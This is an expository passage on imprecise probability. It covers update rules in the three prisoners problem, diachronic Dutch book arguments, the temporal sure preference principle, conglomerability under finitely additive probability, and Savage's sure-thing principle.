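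A stricter version of the rule requires every sequence of choices to be best under some single distribution, so within each sequence the agent chooses exactly as some precise agent would. *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley 2018) shows that the rules of Moss, Sud and Susanna Rinard cannot justify a consistent preference for bets with known odds over bets with unknown odds when the choices come in sequence, because all three rules share this requirement. Such preferences are one of the usual reasons for adopting credal sets. The weaker rule permits them, since no other pair of choices in Bradley's example beats the cautious pair under every distribution.

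Even when the agent's purchases match a precise probability, nothing about the agent fixed that probability beforehand. It could have set its cut-off at 0.3 or 0.6, and it may choose a different one for a new series tomorrow if that series counts as a separate sequence. If the two series count as one, it can't change its cut-off, because buying up to 0.40 today and up to 0.60 tomorrow is worse in every state than buying up to 0.50 on both days. So the more of its past the agent has to take into account, the closer it comes to betting on H for the rest of its life as if it had one probability, which it chose arbitrarily when it was first offered a bet.

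## Three prisoners: update rules that guarantee a loss

Elga's agent learned nothing between its two offers. An agent that learns needs a rule for revising its prices, and some reasonable-looking rules lead to a sure loss, even though the agent's prices are coherent both before and after the news. A puzzle about three prisoners shows how this happens.

A governor pardons one of three prisoners, A, B and C, by a fair draw and will announce the result in the morning. A asks the guard, who knows the result, to name one of B and C who was not pardoned. The guard can neither lie nor refuse. If B was pardoned, the guard must say "C", and if C was pardoned, the guard must say "B". If A was pardoned, the guard may say either. Let q be the probability that the guard says "B" in that case. A knows nothing about how the guard chooses between the two names, so A's credal set contains a distribution for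 every q from 0 to 1.

| Who goes free | Guard says | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | "B" | q/3 |
| A | "C" | (1 − q)/3 |
| B | "C" | 1/3 |
| C | "B" | 1/3 |

The guard says "B" with probability q/3 + 1/3, or (1 + q)/3. By Bayes's rule, A's chance after hearing "B" is q/3 divided by (1 + q)/3, which is q/(1 + q). After hearing "C" it is (1 − q)/(2 − q).

The common answer, that A's chance is still 1/3, is right if q is 1/2, but Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, point out that nothing in the story supports this value. If the guard says "B" whenever he can, q is 1 and A's chance after "B" is 1/2. If he avoids saying "B" whenever he can, q is 0. He then says "B" only when C goes free, so A has no chance.

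### Three ways to update

Before the guard speaks, A's chance is exactly 1/3 under every distribution in the credal set. The lower probability of "B" is 1/3, which is positive, so the generalised Bayes rule applies. Conditioning each distribution on "B" changes A's chance to q/(1 + q), which ranges over the interval [0, 1/2] as q varies. Conditioning on "C" gives the same interval. A's precise belief therefore becomes imprecise whichever name A hears, which is an instance of dilation.

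Dempster's rule comes from the theory of belief functions, in which an agent can assign probability to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. Here one third belongs to "B goes free and the guard says 'C'" and one third to "C goes free and the guard says 'B'". The last third belongs to the pair of possibilities in which A goes free. On hearing "B", the agent crosses out every possibility in which the guard says "C". The pair shrinks to one possibility but keeps its whole third, while B's third disappears. Two equal shares remain, so A's chance is 1/2. In terms of upper probabilities,

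U(A | "B") = U(A and "B") / U("B") = (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2.

The same calculation gives 1/2 as the upper probability that A does not go free, so A's lower probability is 1/2 too.

Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed the geometric rule in 1977 as an alternative. An agent using it keeps only those sets that lie wholly inside the news. The pair of possibilities in which A goes free lies partly outside "B", so the agent discards it and is left with C's third. The formula uses lower probabilities instead of upper ones:

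L(A | "B") = L(A and "B") / L("B") = 0 / (1/3) = 0.

The lower probability that A does not go free is 1, so A's chance is exactly 0.

| Rule | A's chance after "B" | A's chance after "C" | Values of q that give these answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Bayes | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | all of them |
| Dempster | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 after "B", 0 after "C" |
| Geometric | 0 | 0 | 0 after "B", 1 after "C" |

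### Two sure losses

A ticket pays 60 if A goes free. Before the guard speaks, every agent described above values it at exactly 20. A trader offers the Dempster agent 21 for such a ticket, and the agent sells. After the guard names someone, the agent values the ticket at 30, so it buys the ticket back when the trader offers it for 29.

| Dempster agent | A goes free | A does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the ticket for 21 | −39 | 21 |
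| Buys it back for 29 | 31 | −29 |
| Total | −8 | −8 |

The geometric agent loses by trading in the opposite order. It buys the ticket for 19. Whichever name it then hears, it decides the ticket is worthless and sells it for 1.

| Geometric agent | A goes free | A does not |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket for 19 | 41 | −19 |
| Sells it for 1 | −59 | 1 |
| Total | −18 | −18 |

The trader needs no information about the pardon or the guard. It is enough to know which rule the agent follows.

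Each agent errs by changing its assumption about the guard to suit what he says. The Dempster agent reaches 1/2 after "B" by assuming that the guard says "B" whenever he can, and 1/2 after "C" by assuming that he says "C" whenever he can, but at most one of these assumptions can be true.

An agent with a single distribution can make the same mistake by conditioning on the wrong proposition. If the guard says "B", the agent might condition on "B will not go free" and ignore how it learned this. A's chance is then 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 1/2. If the guard says "C", the same reasoning again gives 1/2. But "B will not go free" and "C will not go free" are both true when A has the pardon, so they are not mutually exclusive alternatives. This agent has the same prices as the Dempster agent and also loses 8.

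### Why the generalised Bayes rule escapes

By the law of total probability, every distribution in the credal set satisfies

P(A) = P("B") × P(A | "B") + P("C") × P(A | "C").

A's initial chance of 1/3 is therefore a weighted average of the two later chances, so they cannot both be above 1/3 or both below it. If q is 1/4, for instance, A's chance falls to 1/5 after "B" and rises to 3/7 after "C".

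Gong and Meng use this fact to prove that the generalised Bayes rule never causes the kind of loss shown above. Suppose that for some event A, the conditional lower probability exceeded L(A) whatever the agent learned. Choose a distribution P in the credal set with P(A) = L(A). Its conditional probabilities of A are at least as high as the conditional lower probabilities, so they all exceed L(A) too. But their weighted average is P(A), which equals L(A), and an average can't be smaller than everything it averages. So at least one conditional lower probability is no higher than L(A), and by the same reasoning at least one conditional upper probability is no lower than U(A). This rules out the Dempster agent's loss, which requires every conditional lower probability to be above U(A), and the geometric agent's loss, which requires every conditional upper probability to be below L(A).

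The argument Schervish and colleagues give for the case of fixed beliefs now extends to trades made after the news, provided the agent accepts each trade only if its lower prevision is positive at the time. Under any one distribution in the credal set, the later trades also have positive expected values, conditional on the message that leads to them, so the trades together cannot lose in every state.

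The generalised Bayes agent uses different values of q for different messages. Its upper limit of 1/2 comes from q = 1 after "B" and q = 0 after "C". Gong and Meng compare this to overfitting, but it does no harm here because the agent uses each extreme only to be cautious. After either name, it sells the ticket only for more than 30 and does not commit to buying it at any positive price. The Dempster agent, by contrast, is also willing to buy at 29.

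The guarantee depends on how the agent chooses. Suppose a myopic maximin agent updates by the generalised Bayes rule and compares whole positions. It buys the ticket for 19. After the guard speaks, someone offers it 1 for the ticket. The smallest expected value of keeping the ticket is 0, so the agent sells, whichever name it heard. It has lost 18, as the geometric agent did. A sophisticated maximin agent would foresee the sale and not buy. An agent that trades only when the trade itself has a positive lower prevision would buy the ticket and keep it, because selling for 1 has a lower prevision of −29.

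### What else follows from the three rules

Gong and Meng compare the rules for a broad class of credal sets, those whose lower probabilities satisfy L(A or B) + L(A and B) ≥ L(A) + L(B) for all events A and B. Wherever the rules apply, the interval from the generalised Bayes rule contains the intervals from Dempster's rule and the geometric rule. If Dempster's rule raises a probability above its initial range whatever happens, and the geometric rule lowers it below that range, as in the prisoners' case, then the generalised Bayes interval must extend beyond the initial range on both sides.

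The generalised Bayes rule also never guarantees that new information will narrow an interval. This seems right, since an agent that knew it was about to rule out some values could rule them out already. But if an agent starts in complete ignorance, with a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, neither the generalised Bayes rule nor the geometric rule will change this interval after any news with a positive lower probability. Dempster's rule can change it, but allows sure losses.

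An agent with a wide interval may still have a clear choice. Suppose A hears "B" and can then exchange fates with C, as a contestant in the Monty Hall problem can switch doors. C's chance is 1/(1 + q), which is at least 1/2 for every q, while A's is at most 1/2. Exchanging can't lower A's chance, so A doesn't need to know the guard's habit to make this choice.

Combining statistics can also lead to a sure loss, even without an unusual update rule. Suppose a treatment cures 90% of mild cases and 30% of severe ones, while the standard remedy cures 80% and 20%. If three quarters of the treated patients are severe cases and three quarters of the others are mild, the overall cure rates are 45% for the treatment and 65% for the standard remedy. This reversal is Simpson's paradox. Now suppose an agent owns a ticket that pays 1 if a new patient, who is due to get the treatment, recovers. Relying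 on the overall rates, the agent would pay 0.1 to switch the patient to the standard remedy. Once it learns whether the case is mild or severe, it would pay 0.05 to switch the patient back. It then holds the same ticket it started with and has lost 0.15. Gong and Meng prove that Simpson's paradox is equivalent to a sure loss of this kind, which arises from averaging the two cure rates over different mixes of patients.

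Dempster's rule can be defended, depending on what the news means. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and a boxer fights a wrestler about whom the agent knows nothing. A witness reports that the results agree, meaning heads and a win for the boxer, or tails and a win for the wrestler. Dempster's rule makes the boxer's chance of winning 1/2, while the generalised Bayes rule leaves it anywhere from 0 to 1. If the witness saw both events and noticed that the results agreed, the generalised Bayes answer is reasonable. But if the witness means that the coin decides the fight, 1/2 is correct. The agent has then learned how the world works, and "the results disagree" was not the other possible outcome of the same observation, so the two reports don't belong in one total-probability calculation.

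This defence doesn't help the Dempster agent in the prison, because the guard's two answers are alternative results of one procedure that the agent knew in advance. The agent might instead deny that its probabilities are betting prices. Gong and Meng allow that if an interval is only an estimate of a true probability, like a confidence interval, then non-overlapping intervals before and after the news may be acceptable. They are not acceptable for an agent that bets on its intervals.

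### The argument for conditioning

A Dutch book is a collection of bets that guarantees a loss. It is diachronic if the agent accepts some of the bets before learning something and others afterwards. David Lewis devised a diachronic Dutch book argument for Bayesian conditioning, which Paul Teller published in 1973. The argument applies to a much wider range of agents than the two above, because an agent only has to depart from conditioning after one of the possible messages.

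Consider an agent with a single distribution in which q = 1/2. It assigns a value of 20 both to the ticket on A and to a version of that ticket that is called off unless the guard says "B". Suppose it will nevertheless value the ticket on A at 30 if it hears "B". A trader who knows this can proceed as follows.

1. Before the guard speaks, the agent sells the trader a ticket on A for 20, with the sale called off if the guard says "C".
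2. The agent also bets 5 at even odds that the guard will say "B", which it considers fair.
3. If the guard says "B", the agent buys the ticket back for 30.

If the guard says "B", the agent loses 10 on the ticket and wins 5 on the side bet. If he says "C", the sale is called off and the agent loses 5 on the side bet, so it is 5 worse off either way. If the agent's price after "B" were below 20, the trader would reverse the two ticket trades and keep the same side bet, with a stake of half the gap between the two prices. The agent is safe from this scheme only if it plans to revise its price after "B" by conditioning.

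Some critics reply that nobody is likely to meet such a cunning trader. In *Coherence*, Skyrms says that similar complaints about ordinary Dutch books concern the dramatic device, not the underlying logic. The trader only shows that the agent values the same thing in two incompatible ways.

This reply is less convincing when the two valuations come at different times. If two people disagree about A's chances, a trader can profit by buying from one and selling to the other, but nobody concludes that either is irrational. Coherence fixes only the agent's present price for a called-off ticket. Moving from that price to the agent's price after hearing "B" requires a further assumption, such as Walley's updating principle. Jeffrey states the missing conditions in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*. Conditioning on a proposition is right if and only if the agent has become certain of it *and* its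 relevance to every other proposition is the same as before. The second condition fails if, for example, the guard smirks as he says "B" and the agent changes its mind about what his saying "B" indicates.

### When later commitments are fixed now

The force of this objection depends on whether the agent has already committed to its later prices. Zaffalon and Miranda (2013) conclude in *Probability and time* that agents with imprecise beliefs are required to condition only if they fix their later commitments at the same time as their present beliefs.

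The prisoners example shows why it matters that the agent fixes its later commitments now. If it declares now that after "B" it will pay up to 12 for the ticket, it has accepted a deal to buy the ticket at 12, called off unless the guard says "B". Every distribution in its present credal set must make that deal acceptable, so q/(1 + q) must be at least 0.2 and q at least 1/4. The agent therefore can't also hold that q might be anything from 0 to 1. Conversely, if it accepts a called-off deal now, it has committed itself to the same deal if the guard says "B". The later commitments therefore match the present called-off ones, as the generalised Bayes rule requires. Zaffalon and Miranda show that when later commitments are fixed now, present beliefs must also be conglomerable, a condition that matters only when there are infinitely many possible observations.

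If the agent sets its later prices only after forming its present beliefs, it faces a weaker requirement that its present and later commitments must not add up to a guaranteed loss. In the prison example, a single value of q must be compatible with the agent's prices after both names. The agent may set a price of 20 after either name, which fits q = 1/2, or 30 after "B" and 0 after "C", which fits q = 1. If it would settle on 24 after "B", it has acted as though q were 2/3, so its range after "C" must include 15. It cannot settle on 24 after both names, because a trader could buy the ticket from it now at 21 and sell it back at 23 after either name.

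After hearing the guard, the agent may therefore become much more definite about him than conditioning would make it. So Zaffalon and Miranda hold that consistency over time allows changes of mind. They don't claim that rationality always demands even this weaker consistency, but they consider it a useful guide when an agent works out its beliefs.

An agent with precise probabilities has no such freedom. In the Lewis and Teller example, its called-off price after "B" is 20 for both buying and selling. Even the weaker requirement forces its later price to be 20, because any other price completes a Dutch book. An agent with imprecise beliefs about q has a called-off buying price of 0 and a called-off selling price of 30, and between them it has made no commitment that a later price could contradict. According to Zaffalon and Miranda, precise probabilities cannot express the difference between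 having fixed one's later commitments and having left them open. They conclude that conditioning is the only consistent rule in the precise case, and that it is irrational to insist on precise probabilities while updating in some other way.

### Future beliefs as unknown quantities

Troffaes and Goldstein (2013), in *A Note on the Temporal Sure Preference Principle*, consider it unnatural to assume that an agent's later beliefs are fixed now. An agent usually can't list in advance everything it might experience, such as the guard's smirk, and it may also think further about evidence it already has. They make an exception for an agent that makes all its decisions at the start, as a resolute agent does, because its later beliefs don't affect what it does.

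They propose treating the agent's later lower prevision of a gamble X, written Lₜ(X), as an unknown quantity that the agent can have beliefs about now, just as it has beliefs about the pardon. The temporal sure preference principle, which Goldstein first put forward for precise beliefs, connects the agent's present and later preferences: if you are sure that you will prefer U to W at some future time, you should not strictly prefer W to U now. For lower previsions, Troffaes and Goldstein adopt a version in terms of desirability. If a gamble is sure to be desirable to the agent at the later time, it should be desirable now.

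The principle lets later beliefs constrain present ones, whereas conditioning does the reverse. Troffaes and Goldstein think this direction is easier to defend because later beliefs will take account of today's evidence along with whatever the agent learns or works out in the meantime, and because the gamble pays the same whether the agent accepts it today or tomorrow. Under the similar sure-thing principle, an agent that would prefer X to Y whatever it learned should already prefer X. Zaffalon and Miranda, in *The Sure Thing*, derive the sure-thing principle from consistency over time in settings without causal influence, where the principle coincides with conglomerability.

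The temporal principle has exceptions. An agent has no reason to defer to its later beliefs if it expects to forget something important, or if it expects its personality to change, as Dr Jekyll's does when he becomes Mr Hyde. Troffaes and Goldstein therefore present the principle as an assumption to check in each application, not as a basic condition of rationality.

Where it does apply, it has several consequences for lower previsions. Write L₀ for the present lower prevision and Uₜ for the later upper prevision. Then

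- L₀(X) is at least as large as the smallest value that Lₜ(X) could take;
- L₀(X − Lₜ(X)) ≥ 0;
- L₀(Lₜ(X)) ≤ L₀(X) ≤ L₀(Uₜ(X)).

The first condition is equivalent to the principle itself when imposed on every gamble. Under the second, the agent is willing to agree now to buy X later for slightly less than the agent's buying price at that time.

Both losing agents violate the first condition. The Dempster agent is certain that it will value the ticket at 30, so its price today should be at least 30, but is only 20. The geometric agent is certain that it will value the ticket at 0, so it should be willing to sell today for anything above 0, but it pays 19. More generally, the principle protects an agent against any trader who relies only on what the agent is sure to accept. If the agent is sure to find the trader's later offers desirable, the principle requires it to find them desirable now,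 and a coherent set of desirable gambles contains no sure loss. A trader who has to guess which way the agent's beliefs will move has no guaranteed profit.

In the 2013 paper, Troffaes and Goldstein prove that adopting the principle leaves an agent's existing prices unchanged if, for each relevant possibility, the agent might later become certain of it. The Dempster agent doesn't meet this condition, because it knows it will end up at 1/2. The same result holds without a separate condition in their *Foundations for Temporal Reasoning Using Lower Previsions Without a Possibility Space*, because the framework leaves open every coherent lower prevision the agent might later have for what it still won't know.

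With precise beliefs, the inequalities reduce to an equation in which the agent's present expectation of X equals its present expectation of its later expectation. An agent that now values the ticket at 20 may think itself equally likely to value it later at 24 or at 16, depending on how the guard looks when he speaks. The conditional expectation is then a forecast of the later expectation, which differs from it by an unpredictable amount that averages zero.

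Troffaes and Goldstein can show much less for imprecise beliefs. They can't give a useful lower bound on L₀(Lₜ(X)), since the generalised Bayes agent in the prisoners example is certain to lower its price from 20 to 0. They also don't obtain a general rule for updating, because the optimisation problems involved have no neat solution.

One could rule out that fall in price by adding the converse principle that a gamble sure *not* to be desirable later should not be desirable now. For precise beliefs this adds nothing. Troffaes and Goldstein find it far less compelling for imprecise ones, because an agent that doesn't count a gamble as desirable may only lack a view about it. Conditioning also usually violates the converse. For example, the generalised Bayes agent will pay 19 for the ticket this evening, although it is certain that it won't pay even 1 for the same ticket once the guard has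 spoken.

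## Infinitely many possible observations: conglomerability

The prison guard can give only two answers, and the proof that the generalised Bayes rule is safe relies on averaging over them. With infinitely many possible observations, this averaging can fail. An agent that has a single distribution and applies Bayes's rule correctly may then be certain that its probability for an event will rise whatever it learns. De Finetti discovered this in 1930, and the condition that rules it out is called conglomerability.

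### Two whole numbers

Someone will pick two positive whole numbers, X and Y. The agent regards all values of X as equally likely, and likewise all values of Y. Ordinary probability theory has no such distribution, because its probabilities are countably additive, which means that when mutually exclusive events form an infinite sequence, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. The probabilities of all the numbers would therefore have to sum to 1, but the sum would be infinite if every number had the same positive probability, and 0 if every number had probability 0.

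A finitely additive probability satisfies the addition rule only for finitely many events at a time. It can therefore be "uniform" in the sense used here, giving each number probability 0 and the set of all numbers probability 1. Any finite set of numbers then has probability 0.

Suppose the agent thinks neither number carries information about the other. If it learns that X is 1,000,000, the probability that Y is one of the first million numbers is still 0, so Y is larger than X with probability 1. The same holds for every other value of X. But if it learns the value of Y instead, Y is larger only if X is one of finitely many smaller numbers, so the probability that Y is larger is 0.

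Before learning anything, the agent needs a probability for "Y is larger". Averaging over the values of X gives 1 and averaging over the values of Y gives 0, so no probability equals both. An agent that treats X and Y alike and ignores ties will choose 1/2.

A trader can profit from this. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if Y is larger. The agent values the ticket at 0.5, so it sells one to the trader for 0.6. The trader then lets the agent learn X, after which the agent values the ticket at 1 and buys it back for 0.9.

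| Transaction | Y is larger | Y is not larger |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the ticket for 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Learns X and buys it back for 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Total | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Choosing a different probability doesn't help if the trader can decide which number to reveal. An agent that starts with probability 1 will buy the ticket for 0.9. If the agent then learns Y, it will sell the ticket for 0.1, losing 0.8.

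### Two trades, infinitely many commitments

De Finetti's standard of coherence covers only finite combinations of bets. The agent with uniform beliefs about X gives each value probability 0, so it will sell a ticket on any value for any positive price. Suppose it sells a ticket on X = 1 for 1/4, one on X = 2 for 1/8, and so on, halving the price each time. It receives 1/2 in total and has to pay 1 on exactly one of the tickets, so it loses 1/2 whatever the value of X. A defender of uniform beliefs can reasonably reply that nobody completes infinitely many sales.

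This reply doesn't work for the ticket on "Y is larger", because the agent makes only two trades. It has to be willing to buy the ticket back after every possible value of X, but it will learn only one. Berti, Miranda and Rigo (2017), in *Basic ideas underlying conglomerability and disintegrability*, make the same point about a sum of bets, each called off unless a different observation occurs: "only one of its building blocks will come into play".

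The defender can also deny that the agent has to value the ticket at 1 after learning X. Each value of X has probability 0, so Bayes's rule doesn't fix the conditional probabilities, and coherence allows any choice of them. This reply doesn't work for an example by Paul Lévy, which Berti and colleagues describe. Every value of X and every value of Y has positive probability there, although each pair of values has probability 0.

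A coin toss produces a case of this kind. On heads, the organiser picks X = n with probability 1/2ⁿ and then picks Y uniformly. On tails, the organiser does the same with X and Y exchanged. Y is larger with probability 1 on heads and 0 on tails, so its overall probability of being larger is 1/2. The agent then learns X. Each value of X had probability 0 on tails, so by Bayes's rule the agent becomes certain of heads whatever X is. It would have become certain of tails if it had learned Y instead. Its later price for the ticket follows from its present beliefs, and the trader's scheme works as before.

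One defence remains. Suppose the agent sells the ticket for 0.6 and agrees to buy it back for 0.9 only if X is at most N. The sale is worth 0.1 to the agent, and the agreement to buy back adds another 0.1 times the probability that X is at most N. The whole deal is worth

0.1 + 0.05 × (1 − 1/2ᴺ).

This value increases with N towards 0.15. Each additional commitment makes the deal more attractive to the agent, but once the agent has made all of them, the deal loses 0.3 in every state. For any finite N, the agent assigns probability slightly above 1/2 to X being greater than N, in which case it keeps the 0.6 and expects to owe almost nothing.

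Someone who accepts only finite combinations can therefore say, without contradiction, that every finite part of the deal is good and that they never accepted the complete deal. However, an agent that will learn X exactly and then trade at its conditional prices has already accepted the complete deal. Since the agent makes only a few trades, the objection that nobody can place infinitely many bets doesn't apply, but this doesn't show that an agent must make infinitely many conditional commitments.

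### The fifth axiom

A partition divides the possibilities into cells, exactly one of which contains the true state. Here each value of X is a cell. For a coherent set D of desirable gambles, conglomerability with respect to a partition adds an axiom to the four that coherence already requires:

5. If I_B f is in D, or is zero, for every cell B of the partition, then f is in D, or is zero.

If the partition has finitely many cells, the called-off gambles I_B f sum to f, and the sum is in D by axiom 4, so the fifth axiom follows from axiom 4. With infinitely many cells, the fifth axiom is a separate requirement, because repeated use of axiom 4 gives only finite sums.

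Let f be the purchase of the ticket for 0.9. The agent accepts this purchase conditional on every value of X, so by axiom 5 it must accept it outright. It also accepts the sale at 0.6, so by axiom 4 it must accept both together, for a certain loss of 0.3. Therefore no coherent set that satisfies axiom 5 for the values of X can contain all these commitments.

An agent can break the axiom without exposing itself to a sure loss. Suppose its lower probability for "Y is larger" is 0 and its upper probability is 1, but it will value the ticket at 1 after learning X. It may refuse to buy the ticket for 0.5 now and then buy it for 0.9 later. Whatever happens, it ends up 0.4 worse off than if it had bought at once, so it has forgone a sure gain. To satisfy the axiom, it must either offer almost 1 now or stop valuing the ticket at 1 after learning X. A completely ignorant agent, which never pays more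 than a gamble's worst possible payoff before or after learning a number, satisfies the axiom for both X and Y.

Walley also gave a version of the condition for lower previsions, which is weaker because it applies only to cells with positive lower probability. The original agent with uniform beliefs satisfies it trivially, since no value of X has positive probability. Its prices are consistent with vacuous conditional prices, under which it would not buy the ticket back at 0.9. The agent with the coin violates both versions. Berti and colleagues recommend starting from the axiom for desirable gambles, partly because prices do not capture commitments that depend on events of probability 0.

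### Who requires it

Zaffalon and Miranda say the controversy over conglomerability is almost a century old. De Finetti refused to make it a condition of rationality. He repeatedly maintained that a probability conglomerable for a wide class of countable partitions must be countably additive, so accepting the axiom in general would mean giving up uniform beliefs about whole numbers. Williams built his theory on the same finite basis, requiring a sum of acceptable bets to be acceptable only if it has finitely many terms.

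Walley made an exception for bets that each depend on a different cell of a partition. No two of these bets can take effect together, so he held that even an infinite sum of them should be acceptable. Miranda and Zaffalon write in *Conglomerable coherence* that Walley's and Williams's theories can lead to very different conclusions when there are infinitely many possibilities. They think this disagreement stalled the search for a standard theory.

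Much of the disagreement may be about which partitions the axiom should cover. Walley required it for every partition. In *Conglomerable Natural Extension*, Miranda, Zaffalon and de Cooman (2011) suggest that this requirement is the controversial part, and that one could instead require the axiom only for partitions the agent will use to update its beliefs. De Cooman and Hermans (2008) took this approach in *Imprecise probability trees*. They represent the order of events as a tree and require conglomerability only for the tree's cuts, which are sets of points such that every path passes through exactly one of them.

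This intermediate position makes the two-number problem manageable. An agent that knows it will learn X first can give "Y is larger" probability 1, and one that knows it will learn Y first can give it probability 0. If the agent doesn't know which number it will hear, the relevant partition consists of all messages of the form "X is n" or "Y is n". If it has probability r of hearing about X, it should give "Y is larger" probability r. As in the prison, the agent has to consider how the message reaches it. A drawback of this position is that two agents with the same evidence about the numbers will give opposite answers about which is larger if they expect to learn the numbers in different orders.

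### How far it can fail

In 1984 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane worked out exactly how badly a finitely additive probability can violate conglomerability, a result that Berti and colleagues report. Every finitely additive probability is a mixture of a countably additive part, with weight 1 − α, and a purely finitely additive part, with weight α. The purely finitely additive part resembles uniform beliefs about whole numbers, in that some countable partition always has cells whose probabilities under that part add up to as little as one likes. Over all events and all countable partitions, α is the largest amount by which the present probability of an event can exceed the highest probability the agent might give it after an observation.

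An agent that gives 95% weight to an ordinary distribution and 5% to a uniform one can therefore face gaps as close to 0.05 as one likes, but none larger than 0.05. In the coin example, α is 1 because every pair of numbers has probability 0. Learning X or Y changes the probability of "Y is larger" by only 1/2, but other events and partitions must produce gaps close to 1. If the probability takes infinitely many values, the result still holds when every cell must have positive probability, so the problem doesn't depend on conditioning on events of probability 0.

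Countable additivity makes α zero and ensures conglomerability for all countable partitions, but not always for uncountable ones. Additivity can also fail for uncountable collections of events, and under some technical conditions conglomerability then fails for a partition no larger than that collection. Walley's version for prices avoids this problem because at most countably many mutually exclusive events can have positive lower probability.

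For credal sets, countable additivity is sufficient in Walley's sense but not necessary. In one of his examples, the state is a nonzero integer, and the agent will learn its size but not its sign. Under Q₁, each positive number n has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, while the negative numbers have total probability 1/2 but individual probability 0. Under Q₂, each negative number −n has probability 1/3ⁿ, while the positive numbers have total probability 1/2 but individual probability 0. Both distributions therefore give probability 1/2 to the number being positive. But after learning any size, an agent that uses Q₁ alone becomes certain that the number is positive, and one that uses Q₂ alone becomes certain that it is negative. A trader could exploit either agent.

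An agent whose credal set contains Q₁, Q₂ and all their mixtures is safe. After it learns the size, its lower probability for "positive" is 0 and its upper probability is 1, so it has no commitment that a trader could exploit. Walley showed that this credal set satisfies the condition although no distribution in it does. To exploit an agent whose single distribution is a mixture, the trader needs a ticket that pays on positive numbers and on negative numbers of small size. In the prisoners example, the proof of safety used the averages of one distribution from the credal set. That proof doesn't work here, so the agent is safe because its probabilities are imprecise.

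Conversely, mixing two acceptable distributions can produce an unacceptable one. In *Computing the Conglomerable Natural Extension*, Miranda and Zaffalon (2013) construct two distributions over the same kind of numbers that each satisfy the condition for prices. Their equal mixture gives "positive" a probability of 2/3 at the start and 1/2 after any size is observed. Two advisers who held the original distributions would each be safe from a sure loss, but an agent that averaged their opinions would buy a ticket on "positive" for 0.6 and later sell it for 0.55.

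### Working out what the axiom implies

The conglomerable natural extension is the smallest coherent set of commitments that includes the agent's stated ones and satisfies the fifth axiom. It may not exist. Adding commitments can't repair a precise agent that violates the condition for prices, since it has already committed to a price for every gamble.

The obvious method first uses the generalised Bayes rule to work out the agent's price for each gamble after each observation. It then requires the agent to accept now the deal of buying the gamble at whatever that later price turns out to be, and discards every distribution under which such a deal has a negative expected value. Walley's theory stops after this second step, but Miranda and colleagues found that this can be too early. Discarding distributions shrinks the credal set, which can raise the conditional prices and so create new deals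 that the agent has to accept.

An example from Miranda and Zaffalon shows how long this can continue. The state is again a positive or negative whole number, and the agent will learn its size. Each distribution in the credal set has a parameter p.

- Half the probability is countably additive. Size n has 1/2ⁿ of this half, and a share p of that belongs to the positive number.
- The other half is purely finitely additive, so each number gets probability 0 from it. A share 1.5 × (1 − p) of this half belongs to the positive numbers.

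When the agent learns the size, only the countably additive half matters, so its probability for "positive" becomes p. Before it learns the size, it can price a bet on "positive" that is called off unless the size exceeds some very large bound. Almost all the probability above that bound comes from the purely finitely additive half, so the bet's fair price is almost 1.5 × (1 − p). The axiom requires this price to lie within the range of prices the agent might have after learning the size. If p initially runs from 0.55 to 0.65, the axiom removes every p for which 1.5 × (1 − p) falls outside that range.

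| Round | Remaining values of p | Corresponding values of 1.5 × (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.550 to 0.650 | 0.525 to 0.675 |
| 1 | 0.567 to 0.633 | 0.550 to 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.578 to 0.622 | 0.567 to 0.633 |
| 3 | 0.585 to 0.615 | 0.578 to 0.622 |

After each round, the right-hand range matches the range of p from the round before, but the range of p has narrowed again. Each round shrinks the range by a third, and the process never finishes. In the limit only p = 0.6 is left, and this distribution satisfies the axiom. The axiom has reduced the agent's imprecise beliefs to a single distribution without any new evidence.

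In 2011 nobody knew whether the process could need infinitely many rounds. This example answers that question, but Miranda and Zaffalon left open whether the limit is always the conglomerable natural extension. If not, one would have to restart the process from the limit, perhaps many times. They proved that the limit equals the extension when the credal set consists of two distributions and their mixtures, provided the extension exists. For mixtures of any finite number of distributions, it is enough that each cell's upper probability is at most some fixed multiple of its lower probability, with the same multiple for every cell. In their 2017 review, Berti and colleagues could still list only sufficient conditions for convergence, and no necessary and sufficient condition for the extension to exist.

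### Learning one thing after another

Partitions are nested when each one divides up the cells of the one before. If an agent learns X, then Y, and forgets nothing, its partitions are nested, because the first separates the values of X and the second separates the pairs of values of X and Y. The partitions are not nested for an agent that might learn either X or Y.

Miranda and Zaffalon compare Walley's test for a collection of conditional prices with the stricter test of whether some coherent set of desirable gambles that satisfies axiom 5 could produce them. Prices can pass Walley's test and fail the stricter one, but the two tests agree when every conditioning event has positive lower probability or when the partitions are nested. The partitions are nested for an agent that learns step by step and remembers what it has learned, so Walley's simpler test is sufficient for such an agent.

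The extension is also easy to find if the agent states its beliefs in the order it will learn. It first states which bets on the first observation it accepts, and then which further bets it would accept after each result. Miranda and colleagues show that a single round then gives the conglomerable natural extension, even for several nested partitions. Every gamble in the extension is the sum of an accepted bet on the first observation and one accepted called-off bet for each result. The initial lower prevision of a gamble f is L(L(f | B)), the lower prevision of its later lower prevision, so the agent can calculate it by working backwards.

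This procedure avoids the sure loss in the two-number problem because the agent doesn't state a separate overall probability. An agent that states its beliefs about X, and then about Y given each X, arrives at probability 1 for "Y is larger". If it also assigned that event probability 1/2, it would fail Walley's test, even with nested partitions.

### The sure-thing principle

*The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) quotes the story Leonard Savage used to introduce the principle in 1954. A businessman is considering buying some property and thinks the next presidential election matters to the decision. He asks himself whether he would buy if he knew that one party would win, and then asks the same about the other party. Since he would buy in both cases, he decides to buy without waiting for the result.

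*On rereading Savage* (2021) notes that this story doesn't match Savage's formal postulate. The businessman compares two acts, but the postulate concerns two pairs of acts. If the acts within each pair differ only when some event happens, and the two pairs are identical when it does, the agent must rank the acts in both pairs the same way. An agent that uses desirable gambles meets this requirement automatically, because it prefers one act to another when the difference between their payoffs is desirable, and that difference is the same for both pairs.

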